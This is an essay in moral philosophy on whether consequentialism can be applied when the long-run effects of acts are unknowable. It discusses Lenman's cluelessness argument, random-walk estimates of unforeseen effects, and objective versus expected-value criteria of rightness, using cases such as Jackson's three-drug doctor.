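# Cluelessness about long-run consequences and the need for uncodifiable moral judgment

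## Two reasons why a moral standard may be hard to apply

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the paradigm case is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, on which an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain than any alternative open to the agent. Many later consequentialists agree that the right act is the one with the best consequences but drop the claim that goodness consists in pleasure. One old objection is that nobody can apply this standard, because nobody knows everything that will follow from an act. Some philosophers make a different complaint about moral standards in general. They say that applying any such standard takes judgment about the particular case, which no set of rules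 can replace. The two complaints are easy to confuse because both concern a person who does not know what to do.

The difference shows in the choice of someone deciding whether to keep $3,000 in savings or give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets in regions with malaria. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, uses this charity as an example because independent evaluators consistently rank it at or near the top for good done per dollar. Suppose the donor accepts a clear standard, that she should bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone, for all time. As Greaves points out, the evaluators' usual calculation covers the deaths from malaria that the nets avert among children under five, and the years of life those children gain. It leaves out what the surviving children go on to do, the children they have,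 and the effects of all these people on everyone else. The donor's standard covers those effects too, and she has no way of finding out what they will be, so she lacks the facts she needs to apply it.

In a different case, the donor knows exactly what will happen either way. She knows which children the nets would protect, and she knows that if she keeps the money she will spend it on a last month with her father, who is dying in another country. Her standard is also different. She thinks she should be generous to strangers without neglecting her own family. She is still stuck, because she has no rule for getting from the facts to a verdict. Her standard contains no figure for how much absence amounts to neglect or how large a gift amounts to generosity, and there is nowhere to look one up.

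### What makes an act right, and how to choose

A moral theory may offer a criterion of rightness, a decision procedure, or both. A criterion of rightness is a statement of what makes acts right, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. A decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) introduces the idea of a criterion with an example. Malory has promised to take Chris grocery shopping, but Sam calls to ask for urgent help with broken pipes, and Malory goes to Sam. Even someone who is sure that this was right can ask why, and a criterion answers that question.

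Under consequentialism, an act is right if it has the best consequences of those available. Most consequentialists do not recommend using this criterion as a decision procedure. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest form of the theory as one that does use it this way: the agent calculates the expected value of each alternative and picks the highest. But even Bentham did not expect people to run his calculation before every moral judgment. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers need not work out the forces before a shot. Similarly, a stock investment is good because of its total return, yet an investor may do best by buying an index fund without estimating the return on any single share. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, likewise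 argues that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure in which rules dominate, though he thinks trouble can follow if they give rules no place in the criterion.

The distinction only partly answers the complaint that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act. The theory need not ask anyone to calculate them, but consequentialists want to use their criterion to choose among procedures, so they need some idea of which procedure leads to better consequences. A golfer sees within seconds where the ball went, whereas someone who lives by the rule "give a tenth of your income to the best charity you can find" never learns how all of history would have gone under another rule.

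Philosophers also disagree about how much it matters if a criterion is hard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Holly Smith's "Useability Demand", which says that an acceptable moral principle "must be useable for guiding moral decisions". Anyone who accepts this demand will consider a criterion that nobody can use defective, while those who reject it can say that the criterion is true and that human beings are badly placed to follow it.

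### Choosing without all the facts

People often have to choose before they know the relevant facts, and there is a standard way of doing so. Suppose a friend draws one card from a well-shuffled pack, lays it face down and offers a bet. She will pay $30 if the card is a heart and collect $6 if it is not. The person considering the bet wants only to end up with more money.

He does not know what the card is, but he has some information about it, so we can describe his beliefs using credences. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). In Greaves's example, someone who knows only that a coin is about to land heads or tails should plausibly have a credence of ½ in heads. Thirteen of the 52 cards in a pack are hearts, so the bettor should have a credence of ¼ that this card is a heart and ¾ that it is not.

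The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For taking the bet, that is:

(¼ × $30) + (¾ × −$6) = $7.50 − $4.50 = $3

Refusing the bet has an expected value of zero, so a person who goes by expected value will take it. He will probably lose, because three out of four cards are not hearts. The $3 is a way of weighing what he might gain against what he might lose. It doesn't predict the result, since no card would leave him exactly $3 better off. If the card is the seven of clubs, taking the bet leaves him with less money than refusing it, even though taking it has the higher expected value.

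The sum used a probability and a value for each outcome. Greaves takes the probabilities from the agent's credences at the time of the decision, and mentions the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports as an alternative. Both inputs are easy to find for the bet, because the composition of a pack of cards is known and the outcomes are amounts of money. Neither is easy to find for the donor, who would need credences about events centuries away and would have to put a value on lives, friendships and griefs, which are not measured in money.

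### Rules and judgment

A standard is codifiable if someone can state it as rules that give the right verdict without further judgment by whoever applies them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), many moral philosophers once hoped for rules that would provide a decision procedure for any particular case and be worded so that even a person without virtue could understand and apply them correctly.

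A standard can be codifiable without being sensible. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism mentions, as an example of an absurd theory, the view that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Counting the goats may be difficult in practice, but it requires no moral insight. Virtue ethicists, who put character at the centre of morality, point out that instructions such as "do what is charitable" also give a good deal of guidance, but they do so only for people who already have some idea of what charity is. A person with no such idea could understand the grammar of the instruction and still not know what to do, so putting a standard into a sentence is not enough to codify it.

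Judgment is the capacity to see what a case requires when no stated rule settles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "situational appreciation", the capacity to recognise which features of a situation matter morally, as something that typically comes only with experience of life. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives the example of a man who could go to a pleasant party but has a friend in trouble who would welcome comfort. Anybody might know both facts, but if the man has judgment, he sees his friend's trouble as the fact to act on and misses the party. On another evening, the friend might rather be alone or the host might be counting on him, and he would have to see that too. McDowell concluded that no reasonably adult moral outlook is codifiable, while Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, found McDowell's objections to accounts based on principles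 less than compelling. The definitions of codifiability and judgment are neutral between these two positions.

### The full-information test

A person who has trouble applying a moral standard may not be able to tell which obstacle she faces. The full-information test is a way to find out, introduced in this report rather than taken from the works cited. In the test, the agent is given complete descriptions, in non-evaluative terms, of the future that would follow if she did the act and the future that would follow if she did not. If a stated rule is enough to rank the two futures, the obstacle was epistemic, meaning that she lacked knowledge. If ranking them still takes a competent judge, the obstacle was conceptual, meaning that she could have every fact and still have to work out what her standard requires.

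The description must be non-evaluative. It may include who lives and for how long, what each person feels, and every word that anyone speaks, but not that a remark was cruel or a life wasted. Otherwise whoever wrote the description could make the judgment and present it as a fact. The word "pain" both names a feeling and suggests that the feeling is bad, but a description may use it as the name of the feeling. The rule has to meet a similar condition. "Choose the better future" fails it because nobody can apply that rule without already knowing which future is better.

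The bet on the hidden card is an easy case, in which the obstacle to applying the rule is epistemic. The rule is "prefer the future in which the bettor has more money". A complete description of the two futures includes the fact that the card is the seven of clubs, and it shows that the bettor is $6 poorer if he bets. Given that description, a child who can subtract could rank the two futures, and so could someone who doesn't care about the bettor's welfare. Credences and expected values are useful only while the card is face down.

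In the other easy case, a man's wife has died of an illness that a doctor might have caught. A week after the funeral, he asks an old friend whether he should have made her see someone sooner. The friend says, "Yes, you should have." We want to judge whether that was a kind thing to say, and we know everything that followed. The man wept that night, slept badly for a month, and then stopped asking the question. We also know what would have happened if the friend had murmured that nobody could have known. The man would have felt calmer for a while but gone on asking other people for years. We even know the friend's tone of voice and everything he thought before he spoke.

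Simple rules do not seem to settle whether a remark is kind. If a remark were kind whenever it caused less distress than the alternative, it would always be kind to hide a painful truth, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a mistake to hide one from a person who really needs to know it. McDowell adds that kindness cannot be just a tendency to be gentle with feelings, because sometimes what matters is that somebody else has a right, and then indulging a person's feelings is wrong. Meaning well is not enough either. The encyclopedia's entry on virtue ethics observes that adolescents often mean well and still hurt the people they are trying to help. A more promising rule is to tell a painful truth to those who need to hear it and spare everyone else, but somebody still has to decide whether this man needed to hear it that week, and the complete description does not explicitly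 state the answer.

Two people who loved him could agree on every line of the description and still disagree about the remark. Good arguments might persuade one of them. If not, one of them will end by saying something like "You simply aren't seeing it", which is McDowell's example of what people say when they run out of arguments. More facts would not help, because there are none left to find. The obstacle is conceptual, at least until somebody produces a rule that handles this remark and others like it without relying on a word such as "needs", and the test cannot rule out that somebody will.

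A conceptual result does not rule out ignorance. That evening the friend did not know how the man would sleep or what the man would be asking years later, so he lacked facts and also needed judgment. The result also depends on the standard. If the friend had cared only about which answer would let the man sleep better that month, the complete description would have settled the matter.

### The question for the consequentialist

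The donor with $3,000 cannot tell whether giving the money away would meet her consequentialist standard. James Lenman has argued that we cannot know what consequentialism requires because we are ignorant of the distant effects of our acts. This appears to be the bettor's predicament on an enormous scale. The difficulty extends beyond consequentialism because, as Greaves observes, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to the goodness of consequences, so people who also care about promises and rights must consider the future too.

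But suppose the donor could see both futures in full, as the bettor sees the card once it is turned over. She might then be able to rank them by a stated rule. In that case her difficulty was epistemic, and she needs better evidence or a sound way of choosing under uncertainty. Or, like the man's friends, she might have all the facts and still have to make the ranking, and then even perfect foresight would not be enough. Is the consequentialist's difficulty epistemic, conceptual, or both?

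## Lenman's argument that we cannot know what consequentialism requires

James Lenman set out his argument about distant effects in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes the story Lenman used to illustrate it. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Lenman asks us to suppose that Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so perhaps, by consequentialist standards, Richard should not have spared her.

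Even with hindsight, we don't have the answer Richard lacked, because we know only one of the two histories. If Angie had died, different people would have lived in the centuries that followed, and one of them might have been worse than Hitler. Shiller estimates that about 2¹⁰⁰ lines of descent connect Hitler to Angie's generation. This is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so most people of that time who have any twentieth-century descendants have Hitler among them. Angie would also have had a great many other descendants who owed their existence to Richard's whim, and nobody can add up what they all did.

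MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* break the argument into numbered steps. Its core is as follows:

1. Many of the most important acts, and a very large number of trivial ones, affect who will exist later.
2. Acts that affect who will exist typically have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
3. The effects we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the whole.
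4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one whose actual consequences are best, counting all of them.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we have almost no idea whether we are acting rightly.

A consequentialist could accept all five steps and regret the result, so Lenman needs a further premise to turn them into an objection. One candidate is that an adequate moral theory must guide us, which is close to Holly Smith's demand that moral principles be usable. Another, from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that we know some acts are wrong. When Hitler started the Holocaust, he also changed who would exist later, on an immense scale. If consequentialism is true, then, we have almost no idea whether he acted wrongly. But we do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false. This version does not assume that a moral theory must guide us.

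Lenman's other well-known case, retold in Cowen's *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), concerns the effects we can foresee. The planners of D-Day must choose between two French beaches. One is probably a much better place to land, and the future of civilisation may depend on the choice, but the planners have no military reason to prefer either. They do know that a dog will break its leg if they land at the first beach. Lenman thinks this gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose the second. He thinks our everyday choices are similar, in that the few effects we can foresee are tiny beside those we cannot.

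### How a short delay changes who exists

Greaves supports the first step of the argument by showing how an act can affect who exists even if, like most acts, it has nothing to do with having children. Suppose a commuter stops on her way home to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach each point on their routes at a slightly different time than they otherwise would have. This delays some people and speeds up others by a few seconds, and those people affect other people's journeys in turn. Some of these people will conceive a child that day.

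A man's body holds millions of sperm carrying different selections of his genes. According to Shiller, two parents can produce about 70 trillion different combinations of chromosomes. Greaves considers it overwhelmingly likely that delaying intercourse by even a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The couple will still have a child, but that child will differ from the one they would otherwise have had in the way siblings differ.

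Everything this child goes on to do is then a consequence of the commuter's decision to stop. The child will grow up, hold up other people in traffic, and perhaps marry someone who would otherwise have married somebody else. Shiller estimates that each change in who exists leads, on average, to at least two changes in the next generation. Even if the number only doubled each generation, one changed conception would lead to more than eight billion changes after 33 generations.

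A future with different people in it may be no better or worse, since they might behave much as the others would have. But Cowen thinks the twentieth century would probably have gone very differently without Hitler, Lenin and Mao, and he rejects as implausible Tolstoy's suggestion that the "great men" of history had no impact at all. His argument requires only that a few people matter to the course of history. Greaves points out that even if wars and governments came out the same, the differences between what one child does and what another would have done usually matter more than whether one old woman gets across a road.

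One could also resist the argument by denying that all these events are consequences of the commuter's act. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that we often treat a chain of causes as broken when another person makes a voluntary choice. We would not usually say that a shop caused a stabbing by selling the knife. If an act's consequences include only what it causes in this everyday sense, then most of the distant future would not count in evaluating the act. But this fits badly with people's reasons for being consequentialists. Our reason to help famine victims does not seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine. A consequentialist who cares about suffering whatever its source can hardly ignore future suffering because someone else's choice comes in between.

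### Do the effects fade?

If the effects of an act shrank over time, we could ignore the distant ones. G. E. Moore tentatively suggested in 1903 that they do. He reasoned that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose, until the act makes only trifling differences spread over a wide area. J. J. C. Smart was more confident, writing in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

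The commuter example shows why the comparison with a ripple fails. A ripple gets lower as it spreads, but a child is no smaller an effect than the delay that led to the child's conception, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. Moore was right that every later event depends on many circumstances besides the act, but, as Shiller observes, an event can depend on many things and still be highly sensitive to each of them. For example, a change in any one of thousands of earlier events could have prevented a particular person's existence.

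Shiller nevertheless defends a version of Moore's idea for a world with genuine chance, where the laws of nature and the past leave more than one outcome possible. In such a world, Richard's mercy could have led to an enormous number of different futures, not only to ones with Hitler, and so could killing Angie. Shiller argues that genocidal dictators would be about equally common in both sets of futures, because so many chance events lie between Richard and the twentieth century. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack does not make it more likely to be on top after a fair shuffle.

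Shiller also imagines two coins, one of which lands heads 98% of the time and the other tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with one coin and switches to the other whenever a toss lands against the current coin's bias. After a hundred tosses, the last result matches the first coin's bias a little under 51% of the time. The choice of the first coin has almost no influence on the last result, even though each toss depends heavily on which coin is used.

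If Shiller is right, consequentialists could compare acts by the chances of the futures they leave open, and for most acts the distant future would make very little difference. But Shiller acknowledges that it is unclear whether any events are genuinely chancy. The argument also depends on treating the futures an act leaves open as a random sample of all the futures that were possible before it. That seems reasonable for a whim like Richard's, but less so for an act with a lasting tendency, and Shiller accepts that some special acts have one.

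### Do the effects cancel out?

We also can't count on large distant effects, some good and some bad, to roughly cancel out. It is easy to believe they will because the proportion of heads gets closer to one half as we toss a fair coin more times. But what matters for the commuter is the difference between the number of good effects and the number of bad ones, which tends to grow as the number of effects grows.

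Greaves explains this using the theory of random walks. A simple random walk is a series of steps, each of which is equally likely to go up or down whatever the earlier steps did. Suppose that helping the old woman has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each of which makes the world either one unit better or one unit worse. Suppose also that getting her safely across the road is worth one unit. The unforeseen effects could come to anything between −10,000 and +10,000, and the average of all the possible totals is zero. But we want to know how far from zero the total is likely to be. When the number of steps, *n*, is large, the expected size of the total, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, is approximately:

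√(2*n*/π) = √(20,000/3.1416) ≈ 80

A total of 80 might consist of 5,040 good effects and 4,960 bad ones. This is nearly an even split, yet the difference is worth eighty times as much as the help the commuter gave. With a million effects, the split would probably be even closer to equal, but the expected size of the total would be about 800.

We can also work out how likely it is that helping the old woman makes the world better overall. After an even number of steps, the total is always an even number. The known benefit of one unit therefore changes the outcome only if the unforeseen effects come to exactly zero. The probability of that is about 0.8%. The remaining 99.2% divides equally, with 49.6% for totals above zero and 49.6% for totals below it. The probability that the act is better overall is therefore:

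49.6% + 0.8% = 50.4%

So the commuter can be only very slightly more confident that she did good than that she did harm. Real effects vary in size and are not all independent. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if what one child did in a lifetime and what another would have done instead differed in value by less than a little help crossing a road is worth. Greaves concludes that, for any two acts, nobody can justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one of them will in fact have the better consequences.

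### Large benefits and repeated acts

The calculation used a very small known benefit, and Cowen thinks a larger one would make a difference. He imagines a terrorist about to set off a nuclear bomb in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the terrorist would change who is born later and might even lead to another Hitler. Cowen says we should stop the terrorist anyway, and that his own view of consequences gives us sufficient reason to. He recommends "big event consequentialism", which gives special attention to very good and very bad events, and less weight to small ones such as the dog's broken leg.

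In the random walk, how much a larger known benefit helps depends on the number of unforeseen effects. If the known benefit is 100 units instead of one, and there are 10,000 unforeseen effects of one unit each, the act has about an 84% chance of being better overall. With a million unforeseen effects, the chance falls to about 54%. A known benefit makes the act very likely to be better overall only if it is large compared with the square root of the number of unforeseen effects, and nobody knows how many effects an act will have before human history ends.

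Cowen's stronger objection is that we may be less ignorant than Lenman supposes. The destruction of Manhattan could lead to attacks on other cities and a wider collapse, and Cowen sees no new possibility of good that would make up for this. We therefore have some reason to expect the bomb to be bad in the long run too. He also changes the D-Day case to show that a slight clue can be enough. Suppose the first beach would be better in a windstorm, which is unlikely at that time of year, and the planners know nothing else that favours either beach. They should land at the first beach. This meets the demand for guidance when people have such a clue, but the commuter does not seem to have one.

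In another variation, landing at one beach will kill a hundred civilians and landing at the other will kill none. Cowen thinks the planners should obviously avoid killing the civilians, even though they still have no idea which beach is better for defeating Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests this might be right because a human life does not become less valuable when other lives are also at stake. The deaths are a strong reason against the first beach, however much else depends on the landing. This is a good reply to Lenman's claim that foreseeable effects provide only weak reasons. But the planners can act on this reason only if they may treat their ignorance as favouring neither beach. They would then be choosing by expected consequences, while step 4 of Lenman's argument concerns actual ones.

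Joanna Burch-Brown replied to Lenman in 2014. As Shiller summarises her view, a particular act may have massive and unpredictable consequences, but we can still know something about the typical consequences of acts of that type. Her argument is statistical, and the random walk shows how such an argument can work. Suppose that 40,000 commuters each help somebody across a road, and that each act has a known benefit of one unit and 10,000 unforeseen effects as before. The known benefits add up to 40,000 units. The unforeseen effects partly cancel out, so their total typically differs from zero by only about 20,000 units (the standard deviation). The chance that the 40,000 acts together make the world better is nearly 98%, although for each act alone it is still 50.4%.

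A consequentialist could take this as a reason to be the sort of person who stops to help, so it does offer guidance. But the calculation works only if the acts' unforeseen effects are independent and don't tend to be bad. If acts of some type tend to harm the distant future, even slightly, the harm accumulates along with the benefits. For example, saving many children's lives might change the size of a population for centuries. To rely on Burch-Brown's reply, we would have to know that the long-run tendency of a type of act is either good or too weak to matter.

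### Can a true theory leave us without guidance?

Some consequentialists may accept that we cannot know what their theory requires but deny that this counts against it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. The sceptic argues that we do not know what the world is like, because our experiences might be the same if we were dreaming. Few people would infer that there is no world outside our minds. Dorsey argues that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than the sceptic's troubles people who believe in such a world.

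The comparison with scepticism supports the modest conclusion that a theory can be true even if we cannot tell what follows from it, but it does not help the commuter decide what to do. We ordinarily set the sceptic's worry aside because we have no particular reason to think we are dreaming, whereas Lenman gives us reasons from biology to think that our acts have enormous effects we cannot foresee. According to Shiller, Dorsey believes that our lack of evidence about these effects allows us to treat them as we treat the sceptic's possibilities. But we have plenty of evidence that there will be such effects, even though we have none about whether they will be good or bad.

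We can accept the modest conclusion without thinking about dreams. Suppose a snake has bitten a hiker, who has two unlabelled bottles in her bag. One contains the antidote and the other contains poison. The statement "the right bottle to drink from is the one with the antidote" is true but no use to her. It would be odd for her to conclude that the contents of the bottles therefore matter less. She should wish that somebody had labelled them. A consequentialist can likewise say that it still matters which act is best, and wish we could tell which one it is.

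This reply rejects the demand for guidance but does not remove the difficulty about Hitler. Silva, in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, says it is part of common sense that we know, or justifiably believe, some things about whether the acts open to us are right. He adds that we use these beliefs to work out which moral theory is correct. A consequentialist who accepts total ignorance has to give up that knowledge, and with it much of the evidence usually offered for and against moral theories, including her own. She might reply that when we call Hitler's acts wrong, we are judging them by the consequences he could foresee. But then she needs a standard that refers to foreseeable consequences, which step 4 does not provide.

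In a 2026 article in *The Journal of Ethics*, Joe Slater discusses the option of accepting widespread ignorance, along with a reply based on what he calls "closed scenarios". A closed scenario is a case described so that an act's effects cannot spread. Suppose the last two people alive are in a shelter and will both die within the hour, and no other creature is left to be affected. One is in pain, and the other has a tablet that would relieve it. There will be no later journeys to delay and no children to conceive. If giving the tablet has no bad effects during that hour, a consequentialist can confidently say that it is the right thing to do.

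If closed scenarios are possible, they refute the claim that consequentialists can never tell whether an act is right. The people in the shelter use the same standard as everyone else, but they can apply it because their future is short enough for them to know what it contains. Closed scenarios give no guidance to anyone outside them, including the donor and the commuter. Slater does not expect either reply to satisfy many people, though he thinks our dissatisfaction may reveal something about what we want from a moral theory.

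### What a complete description would settle

The full-information test gives everyone the advantage that the people in the shelter have. Suppose the D-Day planners want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and they receive a complete, non-evaluative description of the history that would follow from each landing. In Lenman's case, one landing is probably much better than the other, but the planners cannot tell which. With the description, they could. In the five steps of his argument, Lenman never mentions any difficulty in comparing two histories whose contents are known.

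The test assumes there is a fact about what would have happened if the planners had chosen the other beach. Greaves makes the same assumption, for simplicity, by supposing determinism is true. Lenman also considers just two determinate futures, because he thinks endlessly branching ones would make matters even harder for consequentialists. If the world contains genuine chance, the description would have to list every possible future for each landing and how likely each future is. It would contain far more information, but all of it would still be about what the world is like.

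Cowen's explanation of why the dog seems unimportant introduces a different difficulty. He suspects that Lenman's case depends partly on the Principle of Roughness. We might judge that Beethoven and Mozart are roughly equal as composers, and still think so after someone discovers another short piano piece by Beethoven. We could know every note both men wrote and still find the comparison rough. If comparing two histories is like comparing two composers, the planners might still be uncertain after reading the whole description. Lenman's five steps do not depend on that possibility, because the obstacle they describe is ignorance of fact, which a person who knew all the consequences of her acts would not face.

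## Objective and subjective criteria of rightness

Lenman's argument concerns a version of consequentialism on which the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. Many consequentialists think rightness depends instead on what the agent could expect when she chose. Greaves defines both versions by comparing two acts:

- One act is objectively better than another if and only if its consequences are better.
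- One act is subjectively better than another if and only if its consequences have a higher expected value, given the agent's credences when she decides.

In symbols, let V(X) be the value of the history that would follow if the agent did act X, and let O₁, O₂ and so on be the outcomes that X might have. Let Cr(Oᵢ | X) be her credence that Oᵢ will come about if she does X. Then:

X is objectively better than Y if V(X) > V(Y)

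X is subjectively better than Y if EV(X) > EV(Y), where EV(X) = Σ Cr(Oᵢ | X) × V(Oᵢ)

The symbol Σ means that we add up the products for all possible outcomes. To turn either comparison into a criterion of rightness, we can say that an act is right if no available alternative is better.

The subjective criterion takes its probabilities from the agent, but the values of the outcomes do not depend on her opinion, so an act is not right just because she thinks it is. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, reserves the name "subjectivism" for the view that people act rightly if they do what they believe to be right. On that view, a man brainwashed by years in the army acts rightly when he orders a court martial that he sincerely considers his duty. Mason uses "prospectivism" for views that base rightness on expected value or on some other sensible way of dealing with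 uncertainty.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The two criteria give different verdicts in a case from Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it, and the other will kill him. Jill has read the literature carefully but has no way to tell which is which.

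Jackson gives no numbers for the case, but we can add some. Let partial relief be worth 80, a complete cure 100 and John's death −1,000. For simplicity, suppose that A is certain to work and that Jill has a credence of ½ that B is the cure.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Prescribe B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Prescribe C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

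The expected value of B is (½ × 100) + (½ × −1,000) = −450, and the expected value of C is the same. Jill should prescribe A by the subjective criterion, but she knows that prescribing it is wrong by the objective criterion, because one of the other drugs would do John 20 units more good.

Aiming for the best chance of doing what is objectively right would not help Jill either. Prescribing A has no chance of being objectively right, while B and C each have a 50% chance, so she would have to pick one of them and risk killing John. B has a higher expected value than A only if her credence that B is the cure is above 1,080/1,100, or about 98%. According to Mason, almost everyone who discusses such cases agrees that the doctor should choose the safe drug.

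Jill is certain that A will not have the best consequences, but she still has an excellent reason to prescribe it. So an agent who is unlikely to do what is objectively best may still have a reason to choose one option over another. This matters for the commuter, who can never be much more than 50% confident that stopping to help the old woman will have the better consequences.

### Four possible positions

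People sometimes treat the subjective criterion as if it were only a method of choosing. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, cites a textbook in which Mark Timmons states that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a higher expected utility, and then calls this principle a decision procedure. Feldman replies that a procedure is a series of steps, whereas the principle is a claim about which acts are right. The principle and the objective criterion cannot both be true.

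Whether a theory concerns actual or expected consequences is a separate matter from whether it is a criterion or a procedure. If B is in fact the cure, the four possibilities apply to Jill as follows:

| | Criterion of rightness | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | An act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. Prescribing B is right. | Find out which act would have the best consequences, and do it. Jill cannot carry this out. |
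| Subjective | An act is right if no alternative has a higher expected value. Prescribing A is right. | Work out the expected value of each act, and do the one with the highest. Jill prescribes A. |

A consequentialist can take the criterion from one row and the procedure from the other. Feldman thinks Timmons really meant that the objective criterion is true and that people who do not know which act satisfies it should work out expected values. On this view, Jill would act wrongly by prescribing A, but she would have followed the right procedure.

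Someone who accepts the subjective criterion can also reject the procedure of calculating. *Act-utilitarianism* (Bales 1971; published in Polish as *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, 1973) discusses a person who sees somebody drowning. If he stops to compare the benefits of helping and not helping, he has in effect decided not to help. Critics of utilitarianism added that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on endlessly.

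Bales answered that these objections apply to a method of making decisions and don't show that utilitarians are mistaken about what makes acts right. He was defending only the objective version, but a supporter of the subjective criterion can give the same answer. Jumping in at once probably has a far higher expected value than stopping on the bank to calculate, even if the rescuer never works this out. Peter Railton is also known for separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classifies this kind of view as indirect utilitarianism.

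### Evidence and advice

The separation leaves open which criterion is correct. One argument for the objective criterion starts from Jill's wish to know more. We naturally describe her as wanting to find out which drug she ought to prescribe, but if prescribing A is already right, it is hard to see what she has left to find out.

Suppose a blood test would reveal which drug is the cure. Jill would then prescribe the cure, which is worth 100, so running the test has an expected value of 100, compared with 80 for prescribing A straight away. By the subjective criterion, she should run it as long as any downside of testing is less than 20 units. Mason reports Julia Driver's argument that we still need the objective "ought" to explain why more information would be better. Mason replies that the outcome would be better simply because it would contain more goodness. I think this reply succeeds,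 since both criteria take the goodness of outcomes for granted.

Peter Graham draws a similar argument from advice. A woman has promised Kenneth that she will turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is 6 p.m., but all her evidence indicates that it is not. She asks a friend who knows the time what she is obliged to do, and he tells her she is obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks the friend's answer is true, and that it can be true only if her obligation depends on the facts and not on her evidence.

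Mason thinks the friend's remark is short for a claim about what the friend's own evidence supports. If a reliable colleague told Jill she should prescribe B, she would ask how the colleague knew, rather than reply that the claim was false given her evidence. Once the colleague explained, she would have the same evidence.

To test the argument, suppose the colleague has read a study that leaves him only 90% confident that B is the cure. On his evidence, the expected value of prescribing B is (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × −1,000) = −10. He should still advise Jill to prescribe A, even though he thinks B would very probably be best for John. So a better-informed adviser does not always try to name the objectively best act. He does when he is certain which act that is, but then it also has the highest expected value on his evidence.

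### An "ought" that the agent can act on

The usual argument for the subjective criterion is that moral theories should guide action. Jackson thought that the best results of an act could not guide an agent unless she had them in mind in some way. Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, supports a related idea with an example she credits to Howard-Snyder. In the example, the only way to save somebody's life is to beat Karpov, the former world champion, at chess. An ordinary player is physically able to make the winning moves, since each one only involves moving a piece. But she doesn't know which moves they are, so it seems unreasonable to hold her responsible for failing to make them.

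Mason concludes that a theory must define right action so that agents could reasonably be responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. This may rule out the objective criterion, because nobody seems responsible for effects that she can neither foresee nor control. A defender of the objective criterion could reply that Jill is in a better position than the chess player. She knows how to prescribe B, since she only has to write its name, but she can't reliably pick out the cure. Whether she "can" do the right thing therefore depends on whether we describe it as prescribing B or as picking out the cure, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not settle the dispute.

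The demand for guidance is also a problem for some versions of the subjective criterion. Holly Smith showed this with a case like Jackson's, which Mason adapts. Jill now has three treatments, E, F and G. The patient will most likely lose a foot if she gives him E. One of F and G will cure him and the other will kill him. A more reasonable doctor could work out from Jill's evidence which was the cure, but Jill can't.

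Suppose the relevant credences are those that a reasonable person would have. Jill then knows that E does not have the highest expected value, because a reasonable person could pick the cure. But E is still the sensible choice for her. Her position is the same as the one that seemed to refute the objective criterion.

We could avoid this by using the credences that Jill actually has. But then a doctor who was convinced, on no evidence, that arsenic cures rashes would act rightly by prescribing it. Smith herself thinks such cases do not show that a criterion of rightness is mistaken, so she does not count them against the objective criterion. She accepts both an objective and a subjective "ought", and allows them to conflict. Mason agrees that people need some "ought" that takes account of their actual limitations, but she denies that we can appeal to guidance to decide between the objective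 criterion and one based on reasonable credences.

Her own argument for the latter kind of criterion is that risk matters morally. She compares Jill with a person who must honour her parents but is unsure how. One attitude would slightly dishonour them. Of two others, one would honour them and the other would dishonour them terribly. If honouring them were all that mattered, the slight dishonour would have no merit, just as a cake recipe has no substitute for an essential ingredient. Goodness, however, comes in degrees, so partial relief is worth having even when a cure would be better. In Mason's view, the objective "ought" picks out the option with the most goodness, but the right act is the most rational compromise between goodness and risk.

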